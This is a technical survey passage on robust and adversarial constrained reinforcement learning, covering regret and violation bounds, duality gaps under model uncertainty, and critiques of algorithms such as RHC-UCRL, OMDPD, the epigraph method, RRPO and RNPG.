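Convex relaxation can also bound the output of a neural-network policy when its observations are slightly wrong. If each sensor reading can be off by a small amount, the possible observations form a box. Enclosing each nonlinear unit of the network between straight lines gives lower and upper bounds on every output that hold across the box. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes two training methods that use such bounds. SA-Reg penalizes the largest change that an observation error can cause in the policy. Radial trains against a pessimistic policy that gives better-than-average actions their lowest possible probability and worse ones their highest. Andam and colleagues turn these penalties into a constraint on how much return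 the policy may lose under attack, with a multiplier that adjusts during training. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the return of a policy trained with SA-Reg fell from 6,129 to 401 under the most damaging of three kinds of learned attack, while the constrained version's return fell from 5,763 to 3,866. On another task, Hopper, the constrained version did slightly worse than SA-Reg under attack. Although the bounds on the network's outputs are certified, the bound on lost return is not, because the implementation leaves out some terms of the theoretical bound and estimates the largest reward from observed trajectories. A policy can therefore satisfy the training constraint and still lose more return than the constraint permits.

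## Learning against an opponent that acts during learning

Uncertainty sets, safety margins and convex relaxations all require the designer to describe in advance how the environment may differ from the model. This is hard when the difference comes from people who respond to the agent. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car merging into a busy lane, where a driver may block the car if it pushes in, and others may speed up and close the gap if it hesitates. Competitors and attackers also respond to the agent's actions.

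The best reason to learn from these responses directly is that data collected under one policy may not show how people will respond to another. Suppose the machine's service crew also works for other customers and never visits on more than 7% of working steps. The operator's log comes from a period when the attempt rate was x = 0.1, so 70% of attempts succeeded. At that success rate, the service limit requires an x of about 0.168. But the crew still visits on only 7% of working steps, so the success rate falls to about 0.42 and the machine gets service of 0.068 instead of the required 0.111. A longer log at the old attempt rate would only make the operator more confident in the wrong number. An operator who keeps learning under the new plan will notice the drop and can look for a second crew. (A later section asks whether a wider uncertainty set would already cover such cases.)

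Researchers add an opponent to a CMDP in two main ways. Either its actions help determine the next state, or it sets the costs for each episode.

### RHC-UCRL and an opponent who affects the next state

In the model used by Ganguly and colleagues, the next state depends on two players:

s′ = f(s, a, ā) + ω,

where a is the agent's action, ā is the adversary's action and ω is random noise. The agent knows the reward and utility of every combination of state and actions, but it has to learn f. Each episode lasts H steps and begins in the same state. Write J_r and J_u for the expected totals of reward and utility over an episode. The problem is to choose the agent's policy π so as to

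maximise min_π̄ J_r(π, π̄) subject to min_π̄ J_u(π, π̄) ≥ b,

where both minima run over the adversary's policies π̄. This has the same form as a robust CMDP, with an adversary's policy in place of a transition model.

Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL (robust hallucinated constrained upper-confidence reinforcement learning), extends RH-UCRL, an earlier method by Curi, Bogunovic and Krause that handles the same kind of adversary but no constraint. Both algorithms learn a model that separates uncertainty about f, which more data can reduce, from the irreducible noise ω. The analysis assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that with high probability the true f is always within β standard deviations of the model's prediction.

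Suppose the state is the gap to the car behind, and the model predicts a gap of 12 meters with a standard deviation of 1.5. With β = 2, the true average could be anywhere from 9 to 15 meters. The algorithm plans as if someone could choose the value within this range at every step. Always choosing the most helpful value gives an optimistic total, and the most harmful a pessimistic one. Ganguly and colleagues call these imagined transitions hallucinated. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.3, the range narrows to between 11.4 and 12.6 meters, and the two totals move closer.

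RHC-UCRL repeats four steps:

1. Choose the agent's policy that has the highest penalized reward under optimistic dynamics, assuming that the adversary responds in the most damaging way.
2. Hold that policy fixed and choose the adversary's policy that makes the penalized reward lowest under pessimistic dynamics.
3. Run the two policies against each other in the real environment for one episode.
4. Update the model with the new transitions.

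The penalized reward is

J_r − λ max(0, b − J_u),

where λ is a large fixed number. Ganguly and colleagues call this a rectified penalty because it is zero whenever the policy meets the limit. They avoid an ordinary Lagrangian because the adversary that is worst for reward may not be the one that is worst for utility, a difficulty that the next section covers.

A policy that is safe against every adversary never incurs the penalty, so its score is its worst-case reward, which is at least zero because rewards are never negative. If some adversary can push a policy's utility Δ below the limit, that policy's score is at most R_max − λΔ, where R_max is the largest possible reward. Therefore, if a safe policy exists, the policy with the highest score misses the limit by at most R_max/λ.

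This argument assumes that the agent knows f. While the agent is still learning, it evaluates safety under the optimistic dynamics, so an early policy only has to be safe in the most favorable environment that fits the data. RHC-UCRL can therefore break the limit while its model is poor, and the theory bounds only the total violation. OptPess-LP, the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues, is instead pessimistic about safety and adds an allowance to every estimated cost.

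### How the bounds grow

Ganguly and colleagues bound regret and strong violation over T episodes. Leaving out constant factors, the proofs give

- regret ≤ (L_r + λL_u) βᴴ Cᴴ H^1.5 √(TΓ)
- violation ≤ T R_max/λ + L_u βᴴ Cᴴ H^1.5 √(TΓ)

L_r and L_u measure how sharply reward and utility change with the state and actions, and Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. C depends on how sharply the dynamics, the model's uncertainty and the two policies change with the state.

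The theorem sets λ to T^κ, with κ between 0 and 1/2. A larger λ penalizes violations more heavily but also increases the reward lost to model errors. If β and Γ grow slowly enough to ignore, regret grows as T^(1/2+κ) and violation as T^(1−κ). Setting κ to 1/4 gives both a rate of T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 at a rate of √T. The published violation bound replaces the term T R_max/λ with a factor of 1 + α, which makes the bound look like a √T rate even though α grows as the model's errors shrink. The published condition for sublinear regret, that βᴴ√Γ grows more slowly than √T, also omits λ. With λ = T^κ, βᴴ√Γ has to grow more slowly than T^(1/2−κ).

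The dependence on episode length H is much worse because the bound contains the factor Cᴴ. C is (1 + L_f + 2L_σ) √(1 + L_π² + L_π̄²), where the four constants limit how quickly the dynamics, the uncertainty and the two policies can change. If all four are 1, C is about 6.9, and Cᴴ is about 250 million for an episode of 10 steps. Even if every factor except Cᴴ, H^1.5 and √T were 1, the regret bound would take more than 10¹⁷ episodes to fall below 10 per episode, and the agent can't lose more than 10 in an episode anyway. Ganguly and colleagues note that the bound for RH-UCRL has the same exponential growth. The theorem shows that average regret and violation approach zero, but it gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

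### CartPole, Pendulum and the missing comparisons

Steps 1 and 2 are too hard to solve exactly, so the experiments use neural networks for both players and for the imagined choices within the model's error range. They train the agent's network by gradient ascent on the penalized reward and the adversary's by gradient descent. As in the SOOPER experiments, disagreement within an ensemble of networks measures the uncertainty about f.

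In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright while the adversary perturbs the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity. The cost is the cart's distance from the center, and the total must stay within 30. RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes, with its cost below the limit. RH-UCRL, the only baseline, earned slightly less and persistently exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000.

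A constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so RHC-UCRL's higher reward must come from how the two algorithms trained. Keeping the cart near the center may make the pole easier to balance, in which case CartPole barely tests the trade-off between reward and safety. The result is still better than the penalty argument guarantees, since with λ = 30 and a maximum reward of 500, that argument allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 17.

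In Pendulum, the agent applies torque to keep a pendulum upright, and the adversary perturbs its angle and angular velocity. Each step with the pendulum below a height of 0.7 incurs a cost of 1. RH-UCRL earned more reward here but exceeded the cost limit throughout the evaluation. RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit, and its reward leveled off after about 1,000 episodes.

These results show that the penalty works, but RH-UCRL is an easy baseline because it ignores the constraint. Ganguly and colleagues left out robust CMDP methods, arguing that those methods address uncertainty about a distribution. However, one could train a robust policy on a set of models that covers the same perturbations, then run it against the same adversary. Without that comparison, the experiments don't show that modeling the adversary as a player makes the agent safer.

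The learner also chooses the adversary's policy during training, in step 2. A simulator allows this, but a car on a real road can't control when other drivers block it. RHC-UCRL therefore lacks the main advantage of learning from real reactions, unless the training environment lets the learner control both players. Ganguly and colleagues suggest thinking of the adversary in the merging example as varied traffic patterns. This covers real drivers only if they behave like one of the adversary's permitted policies, which respond only to the current state.

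The theorem measures regret against the worst adversary but violation only against the chosen one, so a low total violation does not by itself show that the policy is safe against other adversaries. The difference in violation between the chosen and worst adversaries would be small if step 2 found the true minimum. If some adversary could push utility Δ below the limit, the adversary that minimizes the penalized reward would cause a shortfall of at least Δ − R_max/λ, apart from errors in the model, and this is close to Δ because the penalty is so large. But a network trained by gradient steps may miss the most damaging adversary, and the experiments do not test the finished policy against a new adversary trained to break it.

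In 2023, Bossens trained an adversary that adapted to a constrained agent's policy. Ganguly and colleagues don't cite this work, and their broader claim is wrong because of it: they believe that theirs is the first work on safety-constrained reinforcement learning under explicit adversarial dynamics. Their narrower claim, to have the first bounds on regret and violation in this setting, is more plausible, because Bossens did not prove comparable bounds. He also needs a nominal model, whereas RHC-UCRL starts without one.

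### Costs that change from one episode to the next

In the other formalism, an online CMDP with adversarial constraints, the transition probabilities stay fixed, but the opponent can choose a new table of costs for every episode, possibly in response to what the agent did before. The agent commits to a policy before it sees the costs. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a defender of a computer system whose constraints depend on what attackers do, in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*.

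Regret in this setting is the shortfall between the learner's reward and that of a comparator, usually the best fixed policy chosen with full knowledge of the costs. A learner succeeds if its regret and constraint violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so that their per-episode averages approach zero.

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no learner can always do this if the comparator only has to meet the limit on average. Their counterexample has one state and two actions for each player. Here it is as a traffic problem, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

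| | Road clear | Road blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Push ahead | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Hold back | reward 0.5, cost −1 | reward 0, cost −1 |

The average cost must be at most 0. Pushing ahead always earns more, but it costs 1 when the other drivers block the road.

The opponent starts by blocking the road and keeps blocking while the agent has pushed ahead in more than three quarters of the rounds so far. If that share never falls to three quarters, the agent's average cost stays above 0.5 and it breaks the limit. If the agent instead pushes ahead for 600 rounds and then holds back for 200, the opponent leaves the road clear for the next 800, so the road is blocked in exactly half of the 1,600 rounds.

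Over these 1,600 rounds, a policy that always pushes ahead would have had costs of +800 and −800, which meet the limit exactly, and a reward of 1,600. The agent earns 600 while pushing ahead on the blocked road, nothing while holding back and at most 800 on the clear road, for a total of at most 1,400. It holds back because it can't know that the road will clear. The opponent then repeats this sequence. Mannor and colleagues prove that an agent that meets the limit in the long run keeps falling behind the comparator by at least a fixed fraction. In the rescaled game, its average reward repeatedly falls to 15/16 or less when the comparator's is 1.

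The comparator's reward of 1,600 is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed. Against this opponent, an agent that always pushed ahead would never have seen a clear road and would have broken the limit in every round. The result therefore shows that a learner can't match that reward, but no fixed policy could have earned it safely against the same opponent either. All the regret guarantees below use the same kind of comparison, so when the opponent reacts to the agent, regret does not measure what the agent would have earned by behaving differently, although violation still measures what actually happened.

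Mannor and colleagues also found the best target that a learner can always reach. If the road is blocked in a fraction q of rounds, the comparator earns 1 per round for q up to 1/2, and then its earnings fall to 1/2 at q = 1. The highest convex curve that never exceeds these earnings is the straight line 1 − q/2. A learner can reach this line by forecasting the opponent's next action with calibrated probabilities and responding to the forecast. With a single constraint, no higher target is always reachable. In the example, where q is 1/2, the target is 1,200.

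### Weaker benchmarks

Later researchers mostly avoided the impossibility result by changing the comparator. For problems with long-term budgets, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) used a comparator they call a K-benchmark in *Cautious regret minimization*. In CMDPs, a common comparator is a fraction of the best reward.

The fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) comes from mixing policies. Suppose that each cost is at most 1, that the limit is 0, and that some safe policy keeps its cost at −ρ or lower in every round. An agent that follows another policy with probability w and the safe policy otherwise has an expected cost of at most w − (1 − w)ρ, which is 0 when w = ρ/(1 + ρ). With this w, the expected cost stays within the limit in every round whatever the opponent does, and because rewards are never negative, the mixture earns at least a fraction w of the other policy's reward. A margin of ρ = 0.25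 guarantees 20% of that reward, and the largest possible margin, ρ = 1, guarantees only half.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) proves that regret against this fraction and constraint violation both grow as √T, up to logarithmic factors. A 2025 algorithm from the same line of work had bounds proportional to √T/ρ², which are 100 times larger when ρ is 0.1. Its regret was also measured against a fraction of the best constrained reward, whereas the new algorithm's is measured against a fraction of the best unconstrained reward. In exchange, the new definition of ρ is stricter, because the safe policy must have the margin in every state and action it visits. If no policy has a positive margin, the fraction is zero and the regret guarantee is trivial, but the violation guarantee still holds. When the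 opponent chooses the costs, the violation guarantee allows safe episodes to cancel unsafe ones.

The algorithm, WC-OPS, estimates each cost from past observations, with some optimism about actions it has rarely tried, and restricts the next policy to those that look safe. An ordinary average is the right estimate if the costs come from a fixed distribution. Old observations can be misleading against an opponent, so WC-OPS gives more weight to recent costs once the total observed violation passes a threshold.

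That threshold is very high. With 20 states, 5 actions, one constraint, a 10% chance of error and a planned run of 100 million episodes, it cannot be reached before about episode 78 million. Until then the algorithm uses the ordinary average, even if the opponent changes the costs in every episode. As with FlexDOME, a practical version would need a much smaller constant than the theorem's.

A fraction of the best reward is also a poor target when the opponent rarely interferes. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original comparator, which meets the limit on average, but its guarantee weakens as the costs change more. The results are for bandits, decision problems with a single state. The paper measures change by C, the distance between each round's average costs and the best-fitting fixed cost table, summed over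 all rounds.

If the agent sees the costs and losses of every action after each round, regret and strong violation are both of order √T + C. In the traffic game with half the rounds blocked, C equals T, so the bound guarantees nothing, as must be the case given the impossibility result. If one round out of 1,600 is blocked, C is 2.

The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only the costs and losses of the action it took. Suppose there are a million rounds and C = 1,000. The algorithm's standard setting gives a regret term of C√T, which is useless because it equals the number of rounds. Extending the opening phase of random exploration to about 32,000 rounds reduces the regret bound to roughly 63,000, ignoring constants. But violation grows to about 33,000, because the agent ignores the limit while it explores.

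### OMDPD and a comparator that is safe in every episode

Zhu and colleagues use a comparator that must satisfy the constraints in every episode, not just on average, and they measure strong violation, in which safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones. For their algorithm, optimistic mirror descent primal-dual (OMDPD), regret and strong violation both grow as √K over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

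OMDPD is consistent with the impossibility result because its comparator is the best fixed policy that meets the limit in every episode, under the costs the opponent chose for that episode. In the traffic game, a policy that pushes ahead with probability p has an expected cost of 2p − 1 when the road is blocked, so p can be at most 1/2. The comparator therefore can't always push ahead and offset the cost of blocked rounds with clear ones.

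This comparator is the robust plan for the set of exactly those cost tables the opponent ends up using. The designer of an ordinary robust plan has to guess that set beforehand. OMDPD isn't given the set in advance either, but it learns as the costs arrive, and its average reward approaches the comparator's.

In each episode the algorithm does the following:

1. It runs its current policy and then sees the full table of costs, including the costs of actions it did not take.
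2. It adds any shortfall to a running total, which never decreases. The price of violating the limit grows exponentially with this total.
3. It adjusts the occupancy measure to increase estimated reward minus the price times the shortfall. The estimates favor actions with little data, and the new measure must fit some transition model that is still plausible.
4. It makes a further adjustment on the assumption that the next episode will resemble the last one.

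The assumption in step 4 helps when the objective changes little between episodes. If the agent also has a perfect simulator and the rewards are fixed, the regret bound no longer grows with K, though the violation bound still does. The proof requires a policy that meets the limit in every episode, since otherwise the comparator doesn't exist. It doesn't require Slater's condition, which matters because an opponent could make the slack arbitrarily small.

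Requiring safety in every episode can make the comparator very cautious. The table gives the target reward for each benchmark in the traffic game over 1,600 rounds.

| Benchmark | 800 rounds blocked | 1 round blocked | Can safe rounds cancel unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy that meets the limit on average | 1,600 | 1,600 | yes, but not always reachable |
| Best target always reachable, from Mannor and colleagues | 1,200 | 1,599.5 | yes |
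| Best policy that meets the limit in every round, from Zhu and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,200 | no |
| Half the best unconstrained reward, from Stradi and colleagues | 800 | 800 | yes |

A single blocked round lowers the target for OMDPD from 1,600 to 1,200, because the comparator must use the same policy in every round, and that policy has to meet the constraint in the blocked one. An agent with zero regret could therefore still earn a quarter less than the road conditions allowed. Safety requires this caution if blocked rounds are dangerous and unpredictable. If they only use up a budget, such as fuel, the target from Mannor and colleagues is a better measure.

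The simulation by Zhu and colleagues is weak evidence for the method. It uses five states, three actions, five steps per episode and 3,000 episodes. In the adversarial version, each episode's costs come at random from seven values between −1 and 1, so the opponent does not respond to the agent. Because the values are symmetric around the limit of zero, any policy chosen before the draw should exceed the limit about as often as it stays below it, and strong violation should grow in proportion to the number of episodes, K. Zhu and colleagues instead report growth in line with √K. Either the published description is incomplete, or the plotted violation lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones.

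## Whether Lagrangian methods remain valid under model uncertainty

A primal-dual algorithm searches for a safe policy by adjusting λ, the penalty for breaking the limit. In an ordinary CMDP, the right penalty gives the value of the constrained optimum. The robust primal-dual algorithms described earlier apply a penalty to worst-case totals in the same way. In the machine example, no penalty gives that value, even though only one number in the model is uncertain.

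### Why a price works when the model is known

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the standard proof of strong duality in a few lines. The proof starts from the fact that the occupancy measures of a finite CMDP form a polytope, a convex set with flat faces. Utility and reward are both linear in the occupancy measure, so plotting each policy's reward against its utility also gives a convex set. The highest reward available at each level of utility is therefore a concave function of that level.

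Maximizing the Lagrangian for a given λ is like lowering a line of slope −λ until it rests on this set. The maximum is the line's height at the required utility b, and the dual problem is to find the slope that minimizes this height. Because the upper edge of the set is concave, some line touches it at b. The height there is the constrained optimum, so the duality gap is zero.

When u is fixed, the machine's points all lie on the line R + G = 2, which has slope −1.

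### The machine's duality gap

In the robust problem, each policy's point consists of its worst-case service and its worst-case reward, and these come from different models. Write v for the service an attempt rate x delivers at u = 0.25. Then v = 2x / (8 + x), or equivalently x = 8v / (2 − v). The worst-case reward, at u = 0.75, is 16 / (8 + 3x). Substituting for x gives

worst-case reward = (2 − v) / (1 + v).

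This curve is convex, so it lies below the line joining its endpoints. That line has slope −27/11 and is the lowest line that stays on or above the whole curve.

| Attempt rate x | Worst-case service | Worst-case reward | Lagrangian at λ = 27/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 19/11 ≈ 1.727 |
| 8/17 (robust plan) | 1/9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2/9 | 16/11 ≈ 1.455 | 19/11 ≈ 1.727 |

The constrained optimum is 1.7 and the dual value is 19/11, so the gap is 3/110, or about 0.027. That is less than 2% of the reward, but the effect on the policy is much larger. Since the curve is convex, the Lagrangian is highest at x = 0 or x = 1 for every λ. An algorithm that maximizes it exactly will therefore never choose the robust plan, only a plan with no service or one that earns 14% less than it could.

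The machine is based on a counterexample by Ma and colleagues, and the formulas in their appendix also give 1.7 and 19/11 for a requirement of 1/9. But their published illustration reports a gap of 21/22 for a requirement of 1, which no policy can meet, because their own expression for the necessary attempt rate then gives a probability of 8. The gap also has the wrong sign. It is the amount by which a supposed optimum of 1/2 exceeds a supposed dual value of −5/11, but by weak duality the optimum can never exceed the dual value. Their theorem that a gap can exist still holds, because every requirement strictly between 0 and 2/9 produces one.

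Wang and colleagues had earlier shown that a different step in the standard proof can fail. They considered how often each policy visits each state and action under its own worst-case model, and proved that the set of these robust visitation distributions can be non-convex. If two policies have different worst-case models, the average of their distributions may not be the distribution of any policy under its own worst-case model. This invalidates a step in the proof but doesn't show that the conclusion is false, and Wang and colleagues said only that strong duality may not hold.

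The machine has a gap even though its robust visitation distributions form convex sets. Neither worst model depends on the policy, so each total has its own ordinary convex set. The gap arises because no single attempt rate gives the average of the visits of x = 0 and x = 1 in both models. That average matches the visits of x = 8/17 if u = 0.25, but those of x = 8/19 if u = 0.75.

Duality gaps can also appear without model uncertainty. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with one known model and a constraint on a measure of the highest cost in a run instead of the total. One action earns 4 and ends the run. The other earns 8, has a cost of 0.5 and lets the run continue. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 0.4, the best safe policy of the kind considered earns about 25.7, while the dual value is 64.8. The gap arises because peak cost isn't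 linear in the occupancy measure.

### Judging the whole Lagrangian under one model

Bossens and Nitanda avoid having two worst models by choosing a single model that is worst for the Lagrangian as a whole. They state that their version of Slater's condition, which requires positive slack under every model, implies a zero duality gap. This holds for each model separately but not for the robust problem.

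The machine satisfies their condition. At λ = 1, its Lagrangian is still 17/9 for every x and u. Any other value of λ gives a higher maximum, so the dual value is 17/9. The highest worst-case reward of a safe plan is still 1.7, so the gap is about 0.19, seven times the gap with separate worst models.

An operator who learned u before choosing x could earn 17/9 by delivering exactly 1/9 of service. The robust problem is harder because the operator must choose x before learning u. An algorithm can therefore converge to the global optimum of this robust Lagrangian, as Bossens and Nitanda prove theirs does, without finding the best safe plan.

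### Tossing a coin before each run

Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin before each run and uses x = 0 for the whole run if it lands heads and x = 1 if tails. The worst-case service is the average of 0 and 2/9, which meets the limit exactly. The worst-case reward is the average of 2 and 16/11, or 19/11. This equals the dual value, so there is no longer a duality gap.

The coin toss helps because the mixture behaves like a policy with a different attempt rate in each model. When attempts rarely succeed, it delivers as much service as x = 8/17, and when they often succeed, it loses only as much reward as x = 8/19. Mixtures have no such advantage in an ordinary CMDP, because a policy that randomizes at each step can always reproduce the mixture's occupancy measure.

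Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*. They allow any mixture of deterministic policies, with one policy drawn at the start of each episode, and define a mixture's worst-case value as the average of its members' worst-case values. Every worst-case total is then linear in the mixing probabilities, so strong duality holds if Slater's condition does.

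Their algorithm treats the problem as a repeated game. One player finds the best deterministic policy for the current λ, and the other adjusts λ in response. The algorithm stops once a computed bound on the remaining gap is small enough, and returns a mixture of all the policies found. On the machine, the policy player would alternate between x = 0 and x = 1, and the mixture would approach the fair coin.

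Finding the best policy for a given λ is easy with two candidates but hard in general. Standard methods choose the best action in each state from current estimates of the values of later states. When the objective is a sum of two worst-case totals, the best action in one state can depend on the whole policy, because the policy determines how much each total loses under its own worst model. Zhang and colleagues prove that no such greedy method works for uncertainty sets in general, and they give a provably efficient solution only for contamination sets.

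Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, since the classical definition lets a policy randomize at each step but not make one random choice and keep to it for a whole run. In practice, the coin toss also leaves half of all runs with no service attempts, which a limit on the average allows but an operator responsible for one particular machine might not accept.

### Conflicting gradients and the epigraph form

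Even with the right multiplier, a learning algorithm may fail because the Lagrangian is hard to maximize. In the machine example with λ = 2.6, the Lagrangian is 1.743 at x = 1 and 1.711 at x = 0, but a gradient method that starts below about x = 0.31 moves to x = 0 and stays there. Near x = 0, each extra service attempt reduces the worst-case reward by more than λ times the service it adds.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, prove that such traps can occur with just two models, for any discount factor above zero. The Lagrangian of a trapped policy can be at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)) worse than the best value. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, that gap is about 1.7, while the total discounted cost is at most 10. In their example, a change that improves the objective under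 one model worsens the constraint under the other, and the two gradients cancel.

The epigraph form replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a target y for the worst-case reward. For each target, the algorithm looks for a policy that minimizes the larger of two shortfalls, that of reward below y and that of utility below b. If it can bring both to zero, the target is attainable and the algorithm raises it; otherwise, it lowers the target. This search is a bisection, so each trial halves the range of possible targets.

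For the machine, the limit requires x to be at least 8/17, or about 0.47. A target of 1.6 requires x to be at most 2/3, so it is attainable. A target of 1.8 requires x to be at most 0.30, so no safe plan reaches it. At a target of 1.7, only x = 8/17 meets both conditions. A search over targets from 0 to 2 locates the optimum to within 0.002 in ten trials.

In each trial, the policy follows the gradient of whichever shortfall is larger. Kitamura and colleagues argued that the two gradients can't cancel because the algorithm never adds them. They claimed that the method finds an ε-optimal policy, one within ε of both the best value and the limits, after about ε⁻⁴ evaluations of worst-case totals.

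According to an erratum now at the start of the paper, this guarantee is incorrect. When two shortfalls are tied, a point counts as stationary if some weighted average of their gradients is zero, even if neither gradient is zero. The erratum gives the example of slopes 1 and −1, which average to zero. Gradients can therefore still cancel at ties, which the epigraph form was meant to prevent.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states, two actions and two models. The worst-case cost is 0.1 for always taking the good action and 0.505 for always taking the bad one. If a gradient method starts from the bad policy with a small enough step size η, no action probability ever moves by more than 3η, so the method stays near that policy. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*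 (2025) also constructs a robust MDP with a false optimum of this kind.

They also prove that finding an ε-optimal policy for a robust CMDP can be NP-hard, even if the transitions are (s, a)-rectangular. Rectangularity makes the problem tractable when there is a single total. With several totals, the algorithm has to handle their maximum, which isn't rectangular even when the transitions are. So unless P = NP, no method, Lagrangian or otherwise, can efficiently find an ε-optimal policy for every such problem.

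Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues give two conditions that are sufficient, but not necessary, to rule out false optima. One is that each policy has a single worst transition model, and the other is that each policy has a robust action-value function, as in rectangular problems with a single total. The machine fails the single-model condition at its optimum, where the shortfall in reward under u = 0.75 equals the shortfall in service under u = 0.25. The epigraph method still works because raising x always increases one shortfall and reduces the other, so the method cannot get stuck at a false optimum.

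The bisection step is still correct if another solver handles each trial accurately. If a trial gets stuck, the algorithm may wrongly reject a target and return a policy with less reward. It may also return an unsafe policy, but for a rectangular uncertainty set the designer can detect this by computing the policy's worst-case utility, which is still easy.

In experiments by Kitamura and colleagues, the epigraph method performed better than its corrected theory guarantees. They used random problems with five constraints and averaged the results over ten seeds. The method quickly found safe policies with low cost under a finite set of models, under a Kullback-Leibler set and in an ordinary CMDP. Lagrangian methods, with or without averaging over past policies, failed to find a safe policy in some of these settings.

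### Penalizing only shortfalls

The Lagrangian fails on the machine partly because it rewards surplus service. At λ = 27/11, x = 1 scores well because it delivers twice the required service, although the operator has no use for the extra. The rectified penalty that RHC-UCRL uses against an opponent that takes actions removes this incentive, because it penalizes only shortfalls.

When λ is above 2.7, the robust plan maximizes the machine's worst-case reward minus this penalty. When λ is above 3, a gradient method with small steps also approaches that plan from any starting point. No duality gap arises because the designer fixes λ in advance instead of solving a dual problem to find it.

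RRPO, the algorithm by Ma and colleagues, also attends to a limit only when the policy breaks it. It is based on CRPO, an earlier method for ordinary CMDPs, and keeps a running target for worst-case reward. In each iteration it evaluates all the worst-case totals and does one of three things:

- If a utility falls short of its limit by more than a tolerance δ, it changes the policy to raise that utility.
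- If the limits hold within δ but reward is more than δ below the target, it changes the policy to raise reward.
- If the limits and the target all hold within δ, it saves the policy and resets the target to the policy's worst-case reward.

RRPO's published pseudocode doesn't change the policy when it resets the target. If it were implemented literally, each later iteration would repeat the reset, and the algorithm would stay at the first policy it saved. CRPO takes a reward step whenever the limits hold, and a working version of RRPO presumably does too.

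The theorem bounds both the loss of reward and the constraint violation after T iterations by a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus an error floor proportional to c, the diameter of the uncertainty set. This diameter is the largest total-variation distance between two models' predictions for the same state and action. An earlier version of the paper omitted the floor. Ma and colleagues added it after a public review discussion on OpenReview revealed that the proof mishandled negative values.

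The floor undermines the reason for using a robust algorithm. By the simulation lemma, a plan that ignores uncertainty also has an error proportional to c, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm for ordinary CMDPs should have the same kind of bound. On the machine, c is 0.5 and the nominal plan falls short by only 0.054. RRPO might do better, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

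The experiments are more encouraging. In a 4 × 6 grid world, the agent can take a short path past obstacles or a longer one that avoids them. Moves always succeed in training, but the test environment is slippery. RRPO learned the longer path, while CRPO learned the shorter one, where a slip can break the limit. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the constraint penalizes speeds above 0.06. When the gravity setting rose from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO had a much lower cost than CRPO.

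However, CRPO does not account for uncertainty, so these two tests show the benefit of planning for the worst case, not of avoiding a multiplier. A more direct test of avoiding a multiplier compared RRPO with a robust primal-dual method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with an energy limit. RRPO earned more reward within the limit, but this was a single task, and the difference could come from tuning.

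In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly and colleagues remove both the running target and the bisection. Their algorithm, RNPG, minimizes costs, and it chooses a policy to minimize the larger of two numbers:

- the worst-case objective cost divided by a large constant λ
- the largest amount by which any constraint cost exceeds its limit

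The algorithm works on whichever is larger, the objective or the excess over a limit, so it reduces the excess when a limit is badly broken and works on the objective when every limit holds.

The solution can break the limit slightly, because the algorithm balances the two numbers against each other. If the machine's objective cost is 2 minus its reward, the shortfall in service is 0.024 at λ = 10 and 0.003 at λ = 100. To remove the violation, Ganguly and colleagues tighten every limit by ξ and assume that the optimal policy satisfies the original limits with a margin of ξ. This assumption is far stronger than Slater's condition, which requires only that some policy have slack. It fails whenever the limit reduces the achievable reward, as it does for the machine, where the optimal plan has no slack.

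If the assumption holds and ξ is known, Ganguly and colleagues claim a safe, ε-optimal policy after about 1/(ξ²ε²) iterations. If ξ is unknown, they claim about ε⁻⁴ iterations and a constraint violation of up to ε. They say their analysis applies whenever an algorithm can evaluate worst-case totals. If the ε⁻⁴ bound held that generally, with constants of reasonable size, their method would efficiently solve the problem that Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues later proved NP-hard. So the bound must need a further condition or contain a factor that can become enormous. The hardness proof uses finite sets of distributions, so it doesn't directly rule out the bound for the Kullback-Leibler sets that Ganguly and colleagues concentrate on.

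RNPG is faster in practice. On four small tasks it took 49 to 177 seconds, while the epigraph method took 191 to 454 seconds at γ = 0.9 and up to 620 seconds at γ = 0.995.

| Method | Main assumptions | Claimed iterations | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures, Zhang and colleagues | one policy drawn per run; Slater's condition | depends on how λ is updated | efficient only for contamination sets |
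| Epigraph form, Kitamura and colleagues | accurate worst-case evaluation; a run can start in any state | ε⁻⁴, up to a logarithm | guarantee incorrect, according to the erratum |
| RRPO, Ma and colleagues | every policy visits every state with some minimum probability | ε⁻² | error floor proportional to c |
| RNPG with ξ known, Ganguly and colleagues | the optimal policy has slack ξ | ξ⁻²ε⁻² | fails if the limit costs reward |
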